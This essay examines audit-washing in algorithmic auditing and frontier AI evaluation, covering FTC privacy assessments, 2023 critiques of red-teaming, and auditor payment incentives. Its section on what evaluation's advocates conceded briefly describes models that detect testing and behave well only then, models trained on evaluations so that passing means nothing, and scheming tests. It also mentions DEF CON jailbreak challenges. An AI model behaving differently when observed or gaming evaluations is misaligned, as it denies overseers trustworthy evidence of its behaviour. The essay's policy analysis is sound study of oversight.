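# Audit-washing and frontier AI evaluation: the warnings of algorithmic accountability researchers

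## What audits and evaluations are, and what audit-washing means

Audit-washing means gaining credit for compliance or safety from an audit too weak to establish either. By 2022, scholars of technology law were using the term in discussing hiring software, social media platforms and corporate privacy programmes. In 2023, governments and AI companies made testing before release central to policy on frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Accountability researchers, the scholars and advocates who study how to hold the builders and users of automated systems accountable for harm, thought this repeated a familiar problem. How far they were right depends partly on what an audit is and how closely a developer's testing meets that definition.

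### Audits, evaluations and red-teaming

An algorithmic audit examines an automated system against stated expectations in order to hold someone accountable for the result. Definitions vary in wording but mostly agree on this. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of the software that forensic laboratories use to interpret DNA evidence, uses a definition that requires an independent assessment, stated expectations and the goal of accountability. It adds that an audit does not end with a thorough analysis of performance. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, likewise treat comparing actual with expected behaviour as one part of a larger accountability process.

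A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, which is more limited than an audit. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave in order to find its faults. Either can be done very well without being an audit.

If evaluators give a model a hundred exercises in breaking into computers and it completes forty, they have made a measurement. For this to be an audit, someone must set a limit beforehand, a named party must be accountable if the model exceeds it, and there must be a consequence, such as a delayed release or a fine. Without a limit set in advance, the developer can call the result reassuring and nobody can show otherwise. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) emphasizes that an effective external audit must end in a determination, such as pass or fail, that other people can act on.

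### Who does the auditing

Researchers sort audits by the auditor's relation to the company. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the field, describes three kinds.

In a first-party audit the company examines itself. The press reported in 2018 that Amazon had examined an experimental hiring algorithm, found that it discriminated against women, and abandoned it. Internal teams have the best access and the best chance of getting faults fixed, but they rarely disclose their results. In a second-party audit the company hires a contractor. HireVue, which sells software for screening job candidates, hired the consultancy ORCAA, whose staff read HireVue's documentation and interviewed people inside and outside the company. In a third-party audit the auditor has no contract with the company. ProPublica journalists analysed a score that Northpointe sold as a predictor of whether a defendant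 would reoffend, and showed that it wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones.

People use these labels inconsistently. Raji and colleagues define a second-party audit as one done by a customer or someone the customer hires, as when a city checks software it is buying. They note that some people would call a consultant on the company's payroll a "third party". Under the stricter usage, any contract with the company rules that label out, so an outside evaluator who signs an agreement to get early access to a model counts as a second party, paid or unpaid, whatever the developer calls it. A plainer name for this arrangement is "commissioned evaluation", meaning an evaluation by outsiders that the developer arranges, whether or not it pays for it.

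Algorithmic auditing was still a young field when developers began to borrow its terms. The survey listed 438 people at 189 organisations with some connection to auditing. Of the 152 who answered the questionnaire, 56 had taken part in an audit. Meredith Whittaker, then faculty director of the AI Now Institute, told the researchers that "AI auditing isn't really a thing at this point".

### Audit-washing

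The fullest early account of audit-washing is Ellen Goodman and Julia Tréhu's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, which the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, published in November 2022. They compare audit-washing to greenwashing and ethics-washing, in which a firm gains a reputation for sustainability or good ethics through cosmetic steps. They argue that a poor audit is at best meaningless. At worst, it deflects attention from the harms it was supposed to reduce, or even excuses them, because the company can point to a clean report. Even an honest auditor who follows a vague standard to the letter can produce this false comfort.

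Goodman and Tréhu want anyone who orders an audit to settle four questions, which they label who, what, why and how.

"Who" concerns the auditor's qualifications, independence and access to data. "What" concerns which part of the system is examined, and when. An auditor who sees only code will miss what managers told the engineers to optimise, and a system that passes in the laboratory may still fail in use. "Why" is the objective, such as compliance with a particular law, adherence to a wider ethical norm, or assurance that a product works as its maker claims. They also insist on some structure for imposing consequences on firms that fall short. "How" covers methods and standards, on which they found little agreement. The European Union's Digital Services Act, for example, requires large platforms to undergo yearly outside audits but did not specify a method, so firms such as Deloitte were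 proposing to use their own.

They argue that a well-designed audit can reveal parts of a system that would otherwise stay hidden, and they see financial auditing as a hopeful precedent. When English law first required financial audits in the mid-nineteenth century, auditors had no organised profession or uniform standards. Independent audits became institutionalised in the United States only in the 1930s, after the crash of 1929 and the securities laws that followed.

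Goodman and Tréhu's best contemporary example is the work of the Netherlands Court of Audit, which published a framework in 2021 covering governance, data and models, privacy, IT controls and ethics. The court then applied the framework to nine algorithms used by the government, drawing on documents, interviews and observation, and reported in 2022 that six did not meet the requirements. Goodman and Tréhu concede that a private company might well share its files less readily than one part of government does with another.

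They think even self-auditing might be enough where the law already defines the wrongdoing. A 2021 bill in Washington, DC, would have required businesses to check their own algorithms for discrimination and report to the attorney general, and civil rights law has a settled definition of discrimination. Their evidence is a handful of cases and a reading of statutes and bills, so it shows how audit-washing can happen but not how often it does.

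### The privacy assessments of Google

One of their cases, involving Google, is well documented and included reviews by outsiders. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) often settles a privacy case by requiring the company to undergo regular reviews. Its order against Google required one every two years by a "qualified, objective, independent third-party professional", and Google hired the consultancy Promontory to do the review for 2014 to 2016 (Promontory, 2016). FTC officials called these reviews audits. David Vladeck, then head of the agency's consumer protection bureau, said that auditors would come in and make sure the companies were keeping the promises in their privacy policies.

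Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders*, compared such statements with the redacted reports. She found that the Google reviews tested seven points, including whether Google had a written privacy programme, employees working on it, a process for assessing risks, and procedures for addressing the risks it identified. The remaining points were similar, and Gray judged the whole list too vague or repetitive to mean anything.

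The method made the problem worse, because Google and Facebook had both chosen an "attestation", in which the assessor starts from management's statements and looks for evidence to support them. As Gray summarises it, management asserts that its privacy programme is reasonable, and the assessor relies on that assertion to certify the programme. A security expert she quotes compared a similar kind of certificate to a high jump in which the athlete designs the bar, writes down its height and clears it, and the certifier only confirms that the jump took place.

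The legal scholar Chris Hoofnagle, quoted by Goodman and Tréhu, found that Google submitted an assessment suggesting perfect compliance, although several courts had ruled against the company during the assessment period, in cases that included suggestions of illegal wiretapping. Goodman and Tréhu do not name the cases. Advocate Magazine's *Web privacy litigation* describes one wiretap ruling from those years, *Joffe v. Google* (2013), which concerned Street View cars that had picked up people's unencrypted Wi-Fi traffic. Gray points out that the public version of the first assessment does not mention the bypassing of privacy settings in Apple's Safari browser, which happened during the period it covered, though the blacked-out passages may. In August 2012 the FTC published a proposed $22.5 million settlement with Google over the matter, as Bloomberg Law's *The FTC v. Google Saga* (2012) reported.

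The assessors may well have correctly answered the question they were given. Google's report disclaimed responsibility for the company's compliance with privacy law, so a court ruling against Google did not strictly contradict it. The false assurance arose when officials and the public mistook a check that a programme existed for a check on what Google did with people's data. Hoofnagle blames this confusion. In the abstract reproduced in Public Citizen's *Hoofnagle on the FTC's Privacy Assessments*, he writes that many people in policy wrongly think assessments are as rigorous as a formal audit. Goodman and Tréhu similarly write that an assessment measures a firm against its own goals, while an audit measures it against standards that someone else set.

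Gray thought the arrangement could be fixed, because a sufficiently detailed attestation "will look very much like an audit". MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* (2019) reported that by March 2019 the FTC was reviewing its light-touch approach and investigating whether Facebook had violated a similar order.

### Testing frontier models

*AI Audit Washing and Accountability*, a draft by Goodman and Tréhu dated 22 September 2022, is about algorithmic decision systems, such as those that sift job applicants or allocate benefits, rather than frontier models. Applying the term "audit-washing" to tests for dangerous capabilities extends its meaning and needs an argument.

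The practice took its present shape in 2023. That May, *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and non-profits, described two kinds of evaluation. Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could, for example, mount a cyberattack, and alignment evaluations test whether it is inclined to use such abilities for harm. The paper proposed using the results to inform decisions about training, release and security. In July, *Frontier AI Regulation* recommended that developers test for dangerous capabilities during training and immediately after it, using methods such as red-teaming, and acknowledged that the testing methods were at an early stage.

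In the arrangement that emerged, a developer tests a new model before release and invites selected outsiders to test it too. It then publishes a system card, a document that reports the tests and their results. Many developers also publish a safety framework, their own policy on which test results require which safeguards.

As with Google's seven points, the developer sets the standard. But evaluators of a frontier model try to make it do something dangerous, rather than only checking that the company has a policy against it. A published framework also lets outsiders see the standard, as Gray's security expert had wished. However, while the Washington bill could draw on decades of discrimination law, no comparable rules specified how much help with a biological weapon a model could give before its developer had to withhold the model. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* treats testing as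 an input to governance and leaves it to others to hold developers accountable.

Raji and colleagues warned in 2022 that AI audits would repeat the failures of older ones unless their designers attended to scope, independence, access, standards and transparency. They added that a company might ignore the results, or co-opt even a well-executed audit. In a commissioned evaluation, these problems can arise at six steps, and a failure at one can undermine sound work at the other five.

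1. Payment. The developer pays the evaluator, or at least picks it, as Google picked Promontory. An evaluator that hopes for the next engagement has a reason to be agreeable.
2. Scope. The terms of the engagement fix what the evaluator may ask, and a true answer to a narrow question can pass for an answer to a broad one.
3. Access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. Each of these makes it likelier that they miss a danger that is there.
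4. Publication. The developer usually decides how much of the finding the public reads, and in whose words. Heavy redaction is the reason Gray gives for how little the public learned from the FTC reviews.
5. Consequence. A bad result may change nothing. Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit, received a scathing report in 2020, and promised to adopt some of its proposals.
6. Use in policy. Officials may take the existence of an evaluation as a reason to ask for nothing more. When the FTC brought a case against the identity-protection company LifeLock in 2015, Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen dissented. Her ground, as Gray summarises it, was that the agency should not fault a company's data security if a third-party assessor had approved it.

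## What accountability researchers said about frontier evaluation in 2023

The six steps are a later way of organizing the problem. In 2023 accountability researchers wrote in response to particular events, such as negotiations over a European law and a hackers' convention in Las Vegas, and usually about general-purpose AI or regulation as a whole. They said little about commissioned evaluation. Some of their warnings apply to it directly, while others apply only if a later reader extends the argument.

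Accountability researchers agreed that testing alone would protect nobody, but they disagreed about what else was needed. Some wanted to fix auditing, chiefly by giving outsiders better access and having governments supervise the auditors. Others wanted governments to enforce existing law, ban the worst uses of AI and make companies prove their products harmless. This second group suspected that audits, particularly those a company runs or pays for, would hinder these measures.

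### The European brief of April

In spring 2023 the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. The European Commission's 2021 draft had tied the main duties to "high-risk" uses, so developers of models with no fixed use escaped nearly all of them. In *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI" in the EU's AI Act*, Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues (2023) asked lawmakers to close this gap and hold developers responsible for their data and design choices. Timnit Gebru and Alex Hanna worked at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Amba Kak ran the AI Now Institute, a policy research group critical of large technology companies. According to the AI Now Institute, more than 50 people and organisations signed the paper.

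In the last of their five points, they urged lawmakers not to write any narrow method of testing into the law, because a developer could then comply through a "superficial checkbox exercise". They argued that no settled standard covered the range of harms a general-purpose model can do. Benchmarks, which score a system on a fixed set of test cases, usually report overall accuracy, and a facial-recognition system that scores well overall may be much less accurate for racial and gender minorities. Researchers had agreed on few measures for text generators, and one model has so many uses that no list of tasks can cover them.

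Gebru and colleagues still wanted rigorous scrutiny before release, including documentation, and they wanted civil society and researchers outside the industry to help set the requirements. But they cite no audit of hiring or facial-recognition software and do not discuss who should do the evaluating, so their brief is not a warning about hand-picked evaluators. Their point about scope does apply to frontier evaluation. However, they feared a law that would lock in a poor method, whereas AI laboratories in 2023 tested under no such law and could change their tests from one model to the next.

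A month later, a senator drew the opposite lesson from facial recognition. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, tests face-recognition products and scores the results. At a Senate hearing on 16 May, Richard Blumenthal praised that scorecard and asked whether independent laboratories should produce something similar for AI, according to notes by the law firm Akin Gump (2023). Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called it a great idea. He thought companies should run such tests themselves and that audits were also very important. The two lessons are compatible. NIST sells none of the products it tests, which removes one conflict of interest, but its scorecard can show only the weaknesses that the test measures.

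### Red-teaming in public

On 4 May 2023 the White House announced that leading developers would open their language models to public red-teaming at DEF CON, the largest annual computer-security convention. In August more than 2,200 people took 50-minute turns at eight models from companies that included OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The organisers set 21 challenges, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit-card number or claim to be a licensed therapist. *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms* (Friedler, Singh and colleagues, 2023) reports that judges accepted about half of all submissions as real faults. The credit-card challenge drew more than 2,000 submissions, and players extracted the number in over a thousand of them. Players were trying to break the models, so these figures don't measure how often a model fails in ordinary use.

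In July 2023, the month before the DEF CON red-teaming event, seven AI companies agreed voluntary safety commitments with the White House. Writing on 18 August, a week after DEF CON, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and Metcalf noted in *Can We Red Team Our Way to AI Accountability?* that red-teaming came first among the accountability processes in that agreement. They objected to how much weight officials and companies were putting on red-teaming, but they were not hostile to the event, and Blili-Hamelin belonged to one of its partner organisations.

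Singh and colleagues compared red-teaming with the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a White House statement of five principles. Red-teaming can help with the first, that systems should be safe and effective. It cannot protect people from algorithmic discrimination, secure their data privacy, give an explanation to those affected, or offer them a human alternative to the machine. Red-teamers find flaws in existing plans and safeguards, so Singh and colleagues thought the method could support accountability only once laws and enforcement were in place. Their doubt concerns the last of the six steps, use in policy, and is the most direct response to the July commitments among these texts.

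The October brief by Friedler and colleagues, published by the research institute Data & Society, is more practical. Its five authors, who include all three of the August writers, say red-teaming works when everyone can recognise a success. People can agree that a model has leaked a credit-card number, but they may disagree about whether an output is "fair". Red-teaming also needs a plan, staff and money to fix whatever the testers find, all in place before the exercise starts.

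Red-teaming fails, they write, when a company intends it as "a seal of approval", because testers can vouch only for the tests they ran. The DEF CON event had this limit because the organisers had fixed the 21 challenges in advance. Players could not find unanticipated kinds of fault, and some of them said that it was not really red-teaming.

Two of the conditions that Friedler and colleagues set apply directly to commissioned evaluation. Outside groups need full and transparent access to the system, and their findings should be disclosed. They do not mention payment. They even accept that a company's own engineers can red-team in private, as long as the team includes people far enough from the model's development to spot unexpected failures. Their endnotes cite an audit of commercial facial-analysis products and ProPublica's study of the reoffending score, but they build no argument on either.

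A year later, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) came to a similar view in harsher words in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*. They concede that companies may well use red-teaming effectively in private, but say that offering it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater".

### Other remedies first

*Zero Trust AI Governance* (2023), a joint framework from the AI Now Institute and two advocacy groups, Accountable Tech and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), took a harder line. It came out on 10 August, the day before the red-teaming event at DEF CON. In the press release from Accountable Tech (2023), Sarah Myers West, AI Now's managing director and one of the people behind the April brief, said that "voluntary commitments are no substitute for enforceable regulation". She presented this as a lesson from a decade of trouble with technology and did not name the White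 House agreement, reached about three weeks earlier.

The three groups expected any regime to fail if it depends on voluntary compliance or hands key parts of the process to industry. They counted complex frameworks that rely mainly on auditing among these regimes, and singled out audits by the company itself or by "contracted vendors". They wrote that such schemes look strong on paper but in practice tend to strengthen the biggest firms, overburden small ones and make it harder for regulators to enforce the law.

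Of all the critics' sentences from 2023, these come closest to commissioned evaluation. A commissioned evaluator is a contracted outsider in just this sense. The passage covers AI products of every kind, however, and the groups do not mention tests for dangerous capabilities. Nor do they offer a case or a study there to support the claim about what such audits do in practice. (AI Now argues the point at length in *Moving Beyond Audits*.)

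The AI Now Institute and its partners first wanted agencies to apply existing discrimination, consumer-protection and competition law to AI immediately. They pointed out that the FTC had already forced companies to delete algorithms trained on data they should not have had. Their framework then called for outright bans on several uses of AI, including facial recognition in public places and fully automated hiring. Auditors of algorithms had done some of their best-known work on hiring and facial recognition, and the framework would prohibit the most intrusive uses in both fields.

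The third principle puts the burden of proof on the company at every stage. The groups model this on how the United States approves new drugs. A manufacturer tests a compound on animals, applies for permission to try it on people, runs three phases of trials and submits the results to the Food and Drug Administration, whose reviewers decide whether it is safe and effective. About one in ten drugs that enter trials is approved. The groups say they are not necessarily asking for an "FDA for AI" and that AI rules must move faster.

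In this model the company still does the testing, but it cannot release the product without approval, so a bad or missing result matters more than it would in a laboratory's voluntary evaluation. The remedy therefore addresses the fifth step, consequence, and leaves much of the first four to be settled.

Proof is also harder to define for a chatbot than for a drug. Drug trials test a compound for an intended use, but a general-purpose model has no single use. The April brief, which Myers West co-wrote, had said that no settled standard existed for evaluating such models. Four months later, she and her colleagues wanted companies to prove that those models were harmless. They can answer that any doubt should count against the company selling the model. But a regulator who applied that rule strictly would have to block nearly every general-purpose model. Relaxing it would mean accepting weak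 evidence, which can turn evaluation into a checkbox exercise.

This camp still saw a role for audits. The framework would require yearly assessments of a released system's effects on civil rights and privacy, with independent auditors who have full access to the system and its data, and a public archive of the results.

### Repairing the audit

In November 2023, eleven scholars, most of them at Stanford, published a policy brief titled *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence et al., 2023). They examined four popular regulatory proposals (disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing) and argued that each could miss the harm it was aimed at or conflict with other goals. The group included Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Colleen Honigsberg and Daniel Ho, who had co-written *Outsider Oversight* the year before.

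Auditing had plenty of support by then. Altman had asked Congress for independent audits. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on information policy, had received 1,447 comments after inviting views on AI audits and other accountability policies. The investor Kai-Fu Lee hoped that audits would create market pressure for responsible AI, as he thought they were doing for companies' environmental and social records. Guha and colleagues doubted the comparison, writing that audits may act as rubber stamps where standards are malleable and companies pay auditors "as hired guns".

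Accountability researchers also warned that a frontier policy phrase such as "dangerous capabilities" needs a definition, and that regulators who write it into a rule without further guidance should not expect companies to apply it uniformly. The term "frontier" has the same problem. If a law covers only models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, a developer can avoid it by training several smaller models and combining their outputs.

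Guha and colleagues drafted their longer essay, *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, in 2023, and the *George Washington Law Review* published it in December 2024. It contains the clearest use of hiring audits as a precedent. A New York City law requiring bias audits of AI used in hiring was due to take effect in January 2023, but officials delayed enforcement twice because so many employers and others sent comments and asked what the audit had to contain. The final rule, issued in April, specified the measures, chiefly a comparison of outcomes by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of these, but disputes about its meaning continued. Guha and colleagues conclude that a legal duty to audit is hard to meet when nobody has written the standards first. They were writing about AI audits in general, but a reader can easily extend their conclusion to tests for dangerous capabilities,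 which had even less of a standard behind them.

Guha and colleagues favoured a remedy from finance. In the United States, one body sets the rules for how public companies report their accounts, and another, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, sets the rules for how auditors check them. The government oversees the auditors but does not do the audits itself. They thought this suited a government short of expertise, since fewer than 1 per cent of new AI PhDs were choosing to work in the public sector. They also proposed a scheme for reporting harmful incidents, modelled on those for medicines and cybersecurity, so that officials would learn of faults that testing before release had missed.

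The essay's proposed fix only partly settles whether companies should pay their auditors. Following the convention of financial auditing, the essay says a third-party auditor can count as independent if the company pays it only audit fees. It also mentions a stricter standard, under which the auditor takes no money from the company, as with public inspectors. Since the essay uses "third party" for auditors whom the company pays, its call for more third-party audits would not by itself end the arrangement that AI Now distrusted.

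Guha and colleagues also doubted whether the model was always the right thing to examine. In June 2023, researchers at MIT reported that students with no scientific training, given an hour with chatbots, got the names of four possible pandemic pathogens and directions for making them. Guha and colleagues replied that browsing Wikipedia yielded substantially similar pointers, and suggested that tighter control of laboratories and their suppliers might do more to prevent an attack. Their comparison holds for the chatbots of that summer but not necessarily for later models. It does show that an evaluation's result means little unless the evaluation also measures how far people get without the model.

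### Where the camps divided

The two camps disagreed most about licensing. AI Now and its partners wanted regulators to approve products before sale. Guha and colleagues feared that licensing would shut out small firms and entrench large ones, and they noted that several large companies supported it. A licensing agency would also need agreed testing standards, which might take years to write. But both camps preferred existing agencies to a new super-regulator, at least at first, and both thought industry had too much influence over the rules.

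AI Now disagreed with Guha and colleagues about whether the government knew enough to act. AI Now argued that the harms were visible and the laws to address them already existed. Guha and colleagues argued that the companies held most of the information, so officials should first find ways to get it. AI Now has the better case where civil rights law applies, as it does to a hiring tool, because an agency has little reason to wait for better measurement. But Guha and colleagues are more persuasive on dangerous capabilities, since nobody had yet defined the threshold that a bright-line rule needs.

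None of the critics sorted their doubts by the six steps. Sorted that way by a later reader, they fall out as follows.

| Text (2023) | Mention of evaluators the developer picks | Earlier cases it draws on | Steps most in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gebru and colleagues, April | None | Facial-recognition benchmarks, no audits | Scope, use in policy |
| AI Now Institute and partners, August | "Contracted vendors", for any AI product | Drug approval | Payment, consequence, use in policy |
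| Singh and colleagues, August | None | None | Use in policy |
| Friedler and colleagues, October | Outside red-teamers, without discussing who picks them | A facial-analysis audit, in an endnote | Scope, access, publication, consequence, use in policy |
| Guha and colleagues, November | Paid auditors, for AI in general | Financial and environmental audits; New York's hiring audits in the essay | Payment, scope, use in policy |

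Every row includes use in policy, but only two include payment. No row has a critic using a failed audit of hiring or facial-recognition software to draw conclusions about testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities.

### What evaluation's advocates conceded

People who were building the evaluations had already admitted several of these weaknesses. *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, published in May 2023 after the European brief but before the other texts, lists "overtrust in evaluations" among the method's limitations. Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and his co-authors write that people may put too much faith in the results and release dangerous models under a false sense of security. They call evaluation necessary but not sufficient, and they describe the supply of outside evaluators and auditors as under-developed.

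Most of their other doubts are technical, and the accountability researchers barely discussed them. Testers may miss an ability that a model has. GPT-3, for example, had been available for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason in steps made it considerably more capable. A model may also gain abilities later by using tools that did not exist when it was tested. A model that can detect when it is being tested might behave well only during the test. In each case, an honest evaluator working without restrictions could still wrongly conclude that the model is safe.

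Shevlane and colleagues also warned that if a developer trains a model on the evaluations, by accident or to get through an outside audit, a pass no longer indicates anything about risk. They compared this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the carmaker's software recognised official tests and cut emissions only while they ran. They suggested that auditors keep some tests private. Even with private tests, a developer that keeps only the models that pass may, over the years, end up favouring training methods that produce models which only look safe.

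Several of their proposals go further than voluntary testing. They wanted governments to require external audits of the most capable models and of developers' own risk assessments. They suggested a minimum period for testing before release, including time for outside testers. They thought that in a mature system a developer might need approval from an external auditor or regulator before starting a risky training run. In a footnote, they advised developers not to promise customers a model by a fixed date, because the promise makes it harder to act on a bad result. These proposals come close to what the repair camp wanted, and the paper cites work by Raji and colleagues for the idea of an external audit.

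The larger difference concerns what to test for. The paper defines an extreme risk by scale, for example tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It leaves out harms that depend mostly on how society uses AI. It also leaves out harms from models that do important jobs badly, for which Shevlane and colleagues thought existing tests were more relevant. Accountability researchers mostly studied these excluded harms. AI Now and its partners accused industry leaders of playing up human extinction to delay action on other harms. A developer could therefore carry out every recommendation in the paper without testing for most of the harms that concerned these critics.

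*Model evaluation for extreme risks* is the only one of these texts to name commissioned evaluations of frontier models. ARC Evals, a team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, had tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their wider release to see whether the models could spread and sustain themselves without human help. Its authors include Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models ARC Evals had tested. The paper defines an external audit as the work of an "independent" auditor, but its lists of limitations and hazards omit the possibility that the auditor depends on the developer for fees, access or future invitations.

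## Who pays for and chooses the evaluator

An auditor can come to depend on a company without anyone offering a bribe. A company that chooses its own auditor can hire a lenient one, or hire a strict one once and go elsewhere next time, and other auditors notice who keeps their clients. An auditor who wants the next contract therefore has a reason to settle doubtful cases in the client's favour, and can do so without writing anything false. A harsh finding costs the auditor money this year, while the harm from a lenient one may take years to appear and falls mostly on people who had no part in the contract.

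Lenient auditors can end up with most of the work simply because clients keep choosing them, even if nobody is dishonest. The pressure toward leniency exists only when the client is free to choose its auditor, the auditor wants to be hired again, and the harm from a lenient audit comes late or falls on someone else. A rule that removes any of these conditions should weaken the pressure.

### Evidence from older kinds of audit

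Car inspections are the clearest example of this pressure. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu, Honigsberg and Ho report that car owners pick lenient inspectors when they can choose, and tend to abandon emissions-testing stations that fail their cars. A lenient test saves the owner the cost of a repair and helps the station keep a customer, but it exposes other people to more exhaust.

An auditor that also sells its client other services has more to lose by displeasing the client. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron and also earned consulting fees from it. Many people think the fear of losing such a lucrative client contributed to accounts that overstated Enron's profits by $1.5 billion. Raji and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which financial auditors did worse work when the client was willing to buy other services from them later. In another study, emissions testing stations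 with more to sell were more likely to pass cars that exceeded the limit. But a study of the independent expert reports that takeover targets receive found no similar loss of quality.

Familiarity also seems to affect auditors' judgement. Researchers who analysed nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were more lenient with firms they had inspected before. Rotating auditors between clients is the obvious remedy, but the evidence for it is mixed. In one study of financial audits, companies corrected more of their past accounts in the two years after a new audit partner took over, which suggests that rotation helps. But a new auditor has to learn the firm from scratch, which can take a long time with a complicated client.

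In most of these studies, auditors and clients chose each other, so something other than the payment might explain the leniency. Esther Duflo and co-authors avoided this problem with a two-year randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013. Industrial plants there ordinarily chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had others re-check some of the readings. These auditors reported more accurately and passed fewer plants that were over the legal limit. The plants also cut their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a clean report.

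This is the best evidence that the choice and payment of auditors matter. Raji and colleagues rely on it and summarise it as a result about payment, but the trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much a central fund would achieve alone. An auditor who expects someone to repeat the measurement has a reason to be careful, whoever pays. The re-checks also worked because a second person can measure pollution against a legal limit. If a second team repeated a test of whether a model would deceive its developer, it might get a different answer even if both teams were honest.

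### Proposals for choosing auditors

Company-paid audits are common, and Raji and colleagues do not treat them all as worthless. They classed ten of the thirteen audit schemes they compared as third-party. The audited organisation picks and pays the auditor in six of those ten, including the schemes for company accounts, organic food and California greenhouse-gas reports. A regulator chooses the auditor in the other four, which include nursing home inspections and clinical trial audits.

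All six company-paid schemes require auditors to have accreditation, a formal recognition of fitness to do the work that they can lose. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, may withdraw it from an auditor who certified a supplier later linked to an outbreak of food poisoning, so the auditor bears some of the consequences. Only two of the ten schemes, those for company accounts and greenhouse gases, also require auditor rotation.

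For AI, Raji and colleagues wanted a regulator or an accrediting body to choose the auditor, or a central fund to pay. They also proposed an oversight board modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, either inside a government agency or separate from it. The board could require auditors to rotate, discipline those who broke the rules, and forbid auditors to sell other services to the companies they audited. Guha and colleagues used the same model a year later.

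They preferred accreditation by a professional body to government licensing. Studies of licensed accountants, dentists and teachers found little evidence that stricter licensing improved the work, but licensing does reduce the number of people allowed to do it. They also wanted accreditation to be open to journalists, law firms and public-interest groups as well as academics.

Raji and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is selective because it comes from so many fields, and that the parts of an audit may depend on each other. They suggest that access to a company's records may help only if the auditor is also independent. Frontier evaluation also has the reverse problem, because an evaluator with no financial tie to a developer still can't examine an unreleased model unless the developer allows it.

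### The credit-rating agencies

In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Keller Scholl, a policy analyst who studied the economics of AI for his doctorate, criticised a plan for the government to license private organisations that would compete to certify AI developers. He thought credit-rating agencies had already shown that such a system works badly, and this has become the most common comparison with finance in the debate.

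Before the financial crash of 2008, banks bundled loans and paid a government-certified agency to grade each bundle for safety. If someone at the agency thought a bundle did not deserve AAA, the highest grade, the bank took it to a more compliant competitor. An agency that refused to give the grade lost market share immediately. The penalty for an inflated grade was about a decade away and, Scholl writes, never big enough to threaten the agency's survival.

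He doubts that reputation would work as a substitute. Arthur Andersen's customers abandoned it after Enron, but governments have since chosen not to destroy large accounting firms, because so few are left. The accountants of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a fine of $745,000.

Scholl points out that home buyers want strict fire codes because their own house could burn. Some buyers of AI, however, might prefer a developer with an undemanding certifier, since much of the damage from a dangerous model would fall on third parties. Random assignment was one of the remedies discussed for the rating agencies, but he notes that it would also end the competition that was supposed to make certifiers better.

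His opinion piece contains no evidence about how AI evaluators have behaved. Its account of incentives is persuasive, though, and others have reached the same account independently of his target. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, made the same comparison in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, and proposed that companies and governments pool the money for evaluators.

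The parallel with frontier evaluation is imperfect, however. A bank needed an outside grade to sell a bundle as safe, but in autumn 2026 no law required frontier developers to get outside evaluation, and the European Union's AI Act only recommended it, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). A developer with a strict evaluator therefore did not have to find a lenient one. It could give the strict one less time or not invite it back, so the pressure could also reach evaluators that developers did not pay.

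### Who funds the evaluators

Frontier evaluators are funded in quite different ways. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), the non-profit that ARC Evals became, accepts no compensation for its evaluations. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and free tokens, the units companies use to measure model usage, but its money comes from other sources. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR appealed for funding and said each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. CNBC (2026) reported that by August METR had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024.

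Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, does accept fees. Its policy, *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest*, requires clients to pay a fair market price and forbids fees that depend on the result. Apollo refuses grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and it excludes staff with a financial interest in a developer from that developer's evaluations. These rules stop a developer from buying a particular answer, but Apollo still has a reason to want the next contract, and it is hard to see how a rule of its own could change that.

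Anthropic's arrangement looks most like the old cases. In mid-September 2026 it announced that evaluators from Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would work inside Anthropic. They were to test safeguards and assess whether models behave in line with human values. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for this work. Under a separate business relationship, Accenture also promotes Anthropic's AI tools to other companies. NPR found that neither firm mentioned the potential conflict of interest in its press release.

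This resembles Arthur Andersen's position at Enron, which it audited while also earning money from it in another way. The oversight board that Raji and colleagues proposed could have forbidden the arrangement. Nothing public suggests that the second deal has influenced any finding, and the work had barely begun. Anthropic acknowledged that no settled system for funding independent evaluation existed. It said it was paying Accenture because the work was urgent, and that the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources", as CNBC reported.

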